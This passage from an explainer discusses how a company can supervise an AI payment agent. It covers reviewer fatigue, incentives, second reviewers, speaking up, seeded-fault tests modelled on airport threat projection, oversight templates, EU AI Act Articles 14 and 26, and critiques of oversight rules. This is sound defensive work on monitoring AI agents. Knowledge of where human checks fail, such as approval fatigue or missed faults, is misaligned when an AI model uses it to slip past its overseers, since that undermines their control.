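Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work, but they don't say how long a session should last. The performance of Mackworth's watchers declined within an hour and recovered after a half-hour rest. To guard against this kind of decline, European rules limit airport staff to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. Yet *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (2020), by Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger, found no clear fall in detection when professional screeners worked for an hour. The right limit may depend on the task.

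When people approve an agent's actions, the number of decisions they make may matter more than the time they spend. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered dozens of prompts refused the dangerous command less often. The clerk's 300 held payments and 700 random checks come to 50 a day over 20 working days, which takes about 100 minutes a day. She could do half in the morning and half in the afternoon, with phone calls to suppliers in between. The company can compare her results early and late in each session and adjust the session length.

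When several people take turns supervising an agent during a long run, each new supervisor has to work out what the agent has been doing. Shifts should overlap long enough for the outgoing supervisor to explain what is still unresolved.

### Making the job tolerable

Rest doesn't help much if the work itself is dull or seems pointless. Some of the graders in the workshops felt useless, bored or tired after only 20 minutes. Faas and colleagues used their comments to apply SMART, a model of work design whose letters stand for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable:

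| Characteristic | What the graders wanted | What the clerk could have |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Unusual and borderline answers | Varied exceptions instead of a long list of easy payments |
| Mastery | A clear role, and information about the AI's weak points | A monthly account of which errors she caught and missed |
| Autonomous | A choice of which answers to check | Control over the order of her work |
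| Relational | Contact with colleagues and students | Regular talks with suppliers and the tax specialist |
| Tolerable | A manageable task with a clear end | A fixed number of checks each day |

The workshops had only 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, and didn't test whether the proposed designs would help anyone catch more errors. Making supervision more pleasant may even make it worse. Some graders wanted a humanlike AI colleague to discuss cases with, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias. One felt better looking for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, because taking marks away was unpleasant. If every grader did this, overgenerous marks would go uncorrected. The clerk may similarly prefer helping underpaid suppliers to asking overpaid ones for money back, so the company should let her choose the order of her checks but not which errors to ignore.

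### What to reward

A bonus for every wrong payment she stops would encourage the clerk to block too much, and a bonus for speed would encourage her to block too little. Suppose she receives a for each wrong payment she blocks and loses b for each right one. If she thinks a payment has probability p of being wrong, blocking it pays her when p·a exceeds (1 − p)·b, or when

p > b / (a + b)

The company wants a supervisor to block a payment when p, the probability that it is wrong, exceeds B / (L + B), where L is the cost of missing a wrong payment and B the cost of blocking a right one. If she receives a bonus a for blocking a wrong payment and a deduction b for blocking a right one, she maximises her expected pay by blocking when p exceeds b / (a + b). The two thresholds match if a/b equals L/B. With L at €500 and B at €20, a bonus of €25 and a deduction of €1 would put her threshold at about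 3.8%, the same as the company's.

Someone has to find out afterwards which payments were wrong. If the company pays a supervisor only for catching errors that are easy to confirm, she will neglect the others. It may be safer to pay her a normal salary and review a sample of her decisions with her. Mitchell and colleagues add that the supervisor shouldn't benefit when the output is approved.

People can also check more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on a simulated flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors. A company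 that holds its clerk accountable only for late payments should therefore expect payments to arrive on time, but some of them to be wrong.

The effect was less clear among professionals. In the 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, holding pilots accountable made no reliable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

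### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer catches many of the first one's misses only if both keep checking independently. If each reviewer alone catches 60% of wrong payments and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, which is four percentage points more than one reviewer working alone, for twice the hours.

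This problem affects airline crews as well as students. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared professional crews with pilots flying alone. Automation bias persisted in the crews, and neither training about it nor reminders to verify the automation had a detectable effect. After a false engine fire warning, crew members also remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, as solo pilots had in the earlier experiment.

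The two reviewers should therefore begin with different evidence. When the clerk phones a supplier about a changed account, a colleague could compare the new details with the contract without knowing what the supplier said.

### Speaking up and stopping the system

A second person also helps little if she notices a problem but stays silent. In December 1978, a United Airlines aircraft ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear fault. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but not made him grasp the urgency, and ten people died. Airlines then developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide work and challenge one another, including the captain.

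Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of this training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better as crews, but the studies could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an improvement would be hard to detect. Crew members also still stay silent despite training. In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed more than 1,700 crew members at a European airline, who recalled speaking up in only about half of the situations where they had thought it necessary. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of punishment and of damaging relationships.

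Two hospital experiments suggest that refusing a bad order depends on working conditions as well as courage. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Changing attitudes may also have made the later nurses more independent. Still, a clerk who knows the work and can ask someone else is better able to refuse an instruction from her manager or a recommendation from the agent.

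She also needs to be allowed to stop the agent unnecessarily. If stopping it for an hour costs €200 in delays, and a serious fault left running would cost €20,000, she should stop it whenever she thinks the chance of such a fault is above 1%. When the chance is close to 1%, about 99 out of 100 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. If her manager reprimands her for the first few, she will wait for stronger evidence, and the company will lose more money when a real fault occurs. The company should count unnecessary stops to improve its alarms, and let her stop the agent without asking anyone first.

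### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a company makes an operator responsible for an automated system without giving them enough control over it, the operator can take the moral and legal blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Operators can end up with the blame even if nobody planned it, because an operator's mistake is easier to see than a series of design decisions.

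One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the panel was misleading.

The concept doesn't excuse every operator. The woman supervising Uber's test car in Tempe was partly at fault, but she took more of the blame than the company did. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while she later pleaded guilty to endangerment, in 2023, and received three years' probation.

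A company can guard against this by writing down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. The clerk is responsible for the payments she checks and the decisions she makes. The manager who decided that nobody would read the other 9,000 payments is responsible for that decision, and whoever set the 2% rule is responsible for the errors it lets through. If the company wants the clerk to take on more responsibility, it has to give her the time, the evidence and the authority to act on problems.

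## Testing whether the supervision works, and what the law requires

Writing down who is responsible for which errors doesn't show that anyone catches them. A company can test this by planting known errors, called seeded faults, to see whether the supervisor notices them. It can also compare results with and without her supervision.

Approval counts can't show whether supervision works. Suppose two clerks each review 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 100. Both approve 99% of the payments, but the first clerk catches 80 of the wrong ones and the second catches only 5. Asking reviewers how confident they feel doesn't help much either, as the coding-agent experiment described earlier showed.

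### A test for the payment agent

For each failure on its list, the company first states who should catch it and by when. The clerk, for example, should catch wrong amounts among the held payments before the one-day hold ends. The company needs separate seeded faults for each kind of failure, because a clerk who spots wrong amounts may still be easy to fool on the phone.

Someone other than the clerk then prepares the faults, preferably by copying real errors. To test only the clerk, this person puts the faults into the agent's finished work. To test the whole arrangement, they send false invoices to the agent's inbox. The bank's software has to refuse every test payment, even if everyone approves it. If the test uses forged bank details, a few suppliers have to agree to take part, because the clerk will phone them. Afterwards, someone removes the faults from the accounts and from any data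 that the developer uses to train the agent.

Suppose the company plants 60 wrong amounts among the held payments over three months. In the same period the 2% rule holds 900 real payments, of which 810 are right.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hits | The clerk flags 51 of the 60 seeded faults (85%) |
| Time to detection | She flags 48 of them before the hold ends |
| Quality of correction | She enters the right amount for 42 of those 48 |
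| False overrides | She rejects 16 of the 810 right payments (2%) |

She notices 85% of the faults but corrects only 70% in time. If she does as well on real errors, among the 300 payments held each month she corrects 21 of the 30 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects five or six right ones. Her review therefore cuts the errors from 30 to about 14. The mistaken rejections occur among real payments, so someone has to check each of her rejections afterwards.

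This estimate depends on the seeded faults being as hard to spot as real ones. A direct comparison avoids that assumption. The company can release a random half of the low-value held payments without review and review the other half. An auditor who doesn't know which payments were reviewed then counts the errors in both halves. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the error rate from 10% to 4.8%, the company needs about 400 payments in each half, which takes almost three months. Among ordinary payments, where 1% are wrong, confirming that review halves the errors would take about 4,700 payments in each half. The company shouldn't run this comparison on changed bank accounts, where seeded faults are safer because one forgery in the unreviewed half could cost €15,000.

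### How many seeded faults are enough

If a reviewer misses a share m of all faults, the probability that she catches n seeded faults in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 10% would catch 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if the clerk catches all 29, the company can say with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 10% of such faults. With 28 faults the probability is 5.2%, which is just too high. Stricter claims need many more faults:

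| Claim about the miss rate, with 95% confidence | Seeded faults, all caught |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |

A test that allows no misses also fails many good reviewers. A clerk who misses only 5% of faults has a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The company can allow for this by planting more faults and accepting a miss or two. At most one miss in 46 faults, or two in 61, also supports the conclusion that the clerk's miss rate is below 10%. The company has to choose the number of faults beforehand, because if it keeps planting them until a reviewer has caught 29 in a row, even a poor reviewer will pass eventually.

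In the example above, the clerk missed 9 of 60, so her true miss rate could plausibly be between 8% and 26%. These calculations assume that the faults are independent and representative. Catching twenty-nine copies of the same obvious error would show only that she recognises that error.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage the misses do. The company receives about 60 forged bank notices a year, each worth €15,000. A clerk who misses 10% of them lets six through, which costs the company €90,000 a year, so passing the 29-fault test may not be good enough.

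### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have the longest experience with seeded faults. In threat image projection, their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the machine notifies screeners when they find a projected threat, miss one, or raise an alarm when it projected nothing. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

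In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores on projected threats also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. An earlier study by other researchers had found this link in one dataset but not in another, so this much larger sample is useful support for it.

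However, the scores overstated the screeners' performance. They found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. A company should likewise use seeded faults to compare clerks or follow changes over time, and expect its clerk to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

It is less clear whether planting threats makes screeners better. In laboratory experiments, artificial signals reduced the vigilance decrement, and Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved later searches for rare ones. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images before. The system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so some of the rise could have come from screeners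 becoming more suspicious.

### Drawbacks of planting faults

Some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, for example a tilted bomb beside a laptop and belt lying flat in a tray. These threats were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without such images, the miss rate at the airport would have risen from 11.7% to about 12.8%.

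The choice of bags mattered more. The machine often projected threats into nearly empty trays, but a terrorist would probably hide a bomb in a full bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. The payment company could make the same mistake by putting its false amounts on one-line invoices, when real errors are often in long ones with part deliveries and credit notes.

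Planting faults also makes errors more common, which leads people to catch a larger share of them. Adding 20 wrong amounts a month raises the share of held payments that are wrong from 10% to about 16%. Adding five forged notices a month doubles the number of forgeries, and it still takes six months to plant 29. If the company then stops planting faults, the clerk may catch a smaller share of errors than the company measured. Airports avoid this by running their tests continuously. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study projected images of threats into about 3% of bags all year round.

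The clerk may also start to treat a real fraud as another test. The company should wait until she has finished dealing with a planted fault before telling her it was planted. Airports have the reverse problem, because a screener who learns that the machine projected nothing may assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests as well.

Finally, planting faults is a form of staff surveillance. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. That is fair only if the scores reflect differences between people more than luck, and psychologists measure this with a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

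k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

At the airport, reaching a reliability of 0.7 usually took around 100 images per screener. The formula gives about 170 images for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. As average scores rose towards the maximum, it became harder to tell screeners apart. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

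A result from 60 seeded faults is therefore too uncertain to justify disciplining a clerk. It can still show that the screen, the workload or the instructions need to change. The company should tell staff that it plants faults, explain how it will use the results, and involve their representatives. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technical equipment to monitor employees' performance.

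### Filling in the oversight template

A test result is easier to act on if the organisation has recorded how the supervision is supposed to work. In the template from Gaube and colleagues, an organisation first describes the task and the AI system, then whichever of three layers of oversight it is responsible for: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over time, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties.

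For the payment agent, the description of the task could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay valid invoices on time. Risks are duplicates, wrong amounts, wrong tax, payments to fraudsters and late payment of small suppliers |
| AI system | Reads and matches invoices, works out tax, chooses the account and sends the money. The bank refuses transfers above €20,000. Known weakness: foreign tax |
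| People | Purchasing staff who place the orders, and suppliers who depend on the money |
| Organisation | The finance department sets payment terms. The bank holds each payment for one working day |

The next part covers the people who supervise and the cycle they go through, which Gaube and colleagues divide into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
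|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Clerk and tax specialist | Finance manager | Internal auditor |
| Purpose | Stop single wrong payments | Find patterns of error | Check that the company keeps to tax law and its contracts |
| Tools | Approval screen, supplier phone list | Monthly report, seeded-fault results | Payment records, complaints |
| Monitor | Held payments and changed accounts every day, plus a random sample | Error rates and delays by size of supplier every month | Tax filings and a sample of decisions every quarter |
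| Assess risk | Could the money leave before anyone finds the error? | Has a rate passed its agreed limit? | Has the company broken a rule? |
| Decide | Release if the evidence matches, and record why | Follow limits set in advance | Use the law and the contract |
| Intervene | Correct or block a payment, or stop the agent | Change the agent's limits or instructions | Order the manager to suspend a type of payment |

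Filling in the table shows that a payment to a foreign supplier with a new bank account needs both a phone call and a tax check, so the clerk and the specialist may each assume that the other has cleared it. The company should require both their names on such a payment. Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the template to hiring software, where each of two overseers could leave a decision to the other.

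Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and say it revealed risks they might have overlooked. They filled it in themselves and didn't test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm. Only a test can show whether people follow the plan in a completed template and whether that plan works.

### What to do when the test fails

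The company should set its limits before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever result it got. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose giving an agent more authority only where there is evidence of limited permissions, failure detection, safe recovery and working human control. They warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of control. They offer the rule as a guide and don't claim to have tested it, but it rightly requires evidence before an agent gets more authority, and an agent without that evidence should have less.

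The right change depends on which measure failed. If the clerk finds the faults too late, the company should slow the agent by lengthening the hold or limiting how many payments it sends in an hour. If she finds them in time but enters the wrong amount, a colleague can make the corrections. If she misses faults that software could find, such as duplicates, the company should add an independent check. Longer instructions to be careful are unlikely to be enough.

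If nobody catches a type of fault reliably, the company should narrow the agent's authority. Suppose the clerk catches only 20 of 29 forged bank notices by calling to check them. The agent could keep paying known accounts while a person makes every payment to a new one. If the faults occur in all types of payment and no check reduces the losses to an acceptable level, the company should stop using the agent until something has changed. The company has to repeat the test after each change, because a change can create new problems. For example, a longer hold on payments can create a backlog that makes the clerk hurry.

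### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal duty to supervise AI systems is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products such as machinery, and systems for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the payment agent is probably not high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the same point about many AI agents. But an AI system that monitors and evaluates the clerk's performance could be high-risk, because managing workers is on the list.

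Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, have most of the duties. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in the necessary measures or by telling the user's organisation what to do. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
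- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so that the reviewers don't rely on each other.

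The duty on automation bias is weaker. Skitka's training experiment suggests that a provider could make people aware of the bias and they would still make many of the same errors.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading is questionable, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that deployers will implement those measures.

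Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or requires anyone to plant faults. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe the resulting problem in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. A checklist takes few resources, but supervision that doesn't work may still pass it. An experiment with real supervisors takes many, and its results apply only to one setting.

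These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

### The state of the standards

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry in its notice of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains both requirements and guidance, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A company that only uses a system will therefore have to work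 out more for itself.

The draft could become a standard quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible for it, announced an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on AI standards after a positive enquiry. They then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the measure covers this draft, the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead and takes effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

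Outside the EU process, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, applies to organisations of all types and covers the whole life of an AI system. ISO's catalogue listed it as "under publication", meaning it was in the last production steps. Following the guidance would not by itself create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

### Green's case against oversight rules

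Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from different countries. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. He first argues that people can't do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably judge an algorithm's advice or override it in the right cases.

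He concludes from this that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Suppose critics show that an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud is often wrong, and the agency replies that an official will check every case. If the official can't tell the wrong cases from the right ones, the agency has answered its critics without improving anything, and it can blame the official when a family wrongly loses its income.

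Green proposes that agencies go through two stages before using an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

The proposal would make a test like the payment company's a condition of use, not just good practice. But small agencies may lack the staff to run experiments, and a delay does harm if the algorithm would have made fewer mistakes than the officials it assists. Results may also be better in a trial before approval than in ordinary work a year later, when the officials have got used to the system. That is a reason to test after approval as well as before it.

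### Whether oversight prevents discrimination

Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons for requiring human oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes a test of whether people do prevent it, run by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

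The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Using a fair system therefore reduced discrimination more than having professionals check a system's recommendations.

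*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, reports a similar result with 528 people who screened job applicants. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated system favoured one group, they also favoured that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases.

Field studies of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania are more encouraging. Its workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and that workers were less likely to follow those than correct ones. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that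 the score alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers knew what the caller had said, which the score didn't include. Discrimination is also easier to see by comparing whole groups than by reviewing one application at a time, and Gaube and colleagues assign that comparison to the systemic layer of their template. None of these studies compares organisations before and after a law required oversight, so they show what reviewers do but not the full effect of a legal duty.

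### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Defenders of human review can reply that Green judges it mainly by whether it corrects errors, even though it has other purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including protecting people's dignity, justifying decisions and giving someone responsibility for them.

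A person refused a loan may have facts that the system never received, such as a new job, and needs someone who can listen and change the decision. When EU data protection law allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, it usually gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Statistical testing can't replace this right, because a system with a 1% error rate still gets about one decision in every hundred wrong.

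This reply justifies having a person to appeal to, but not a reviewer who silently approves cases before anyone complains. It also fails if the person who hears the appeal lacks time, evidence or authority. The right to complain then legitimises the system, as Green fears. The argument about responsibility has a similar limit, because naming the clerk can't make her responsible for tax errors she had no way to recognise.

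An organisation can test these purposes too. The payment company could ask a few suppliers to submit some complaints it knows are justified and some it knows are not, then record how many the clerk decides correctly and how long each supplier waits for its money.
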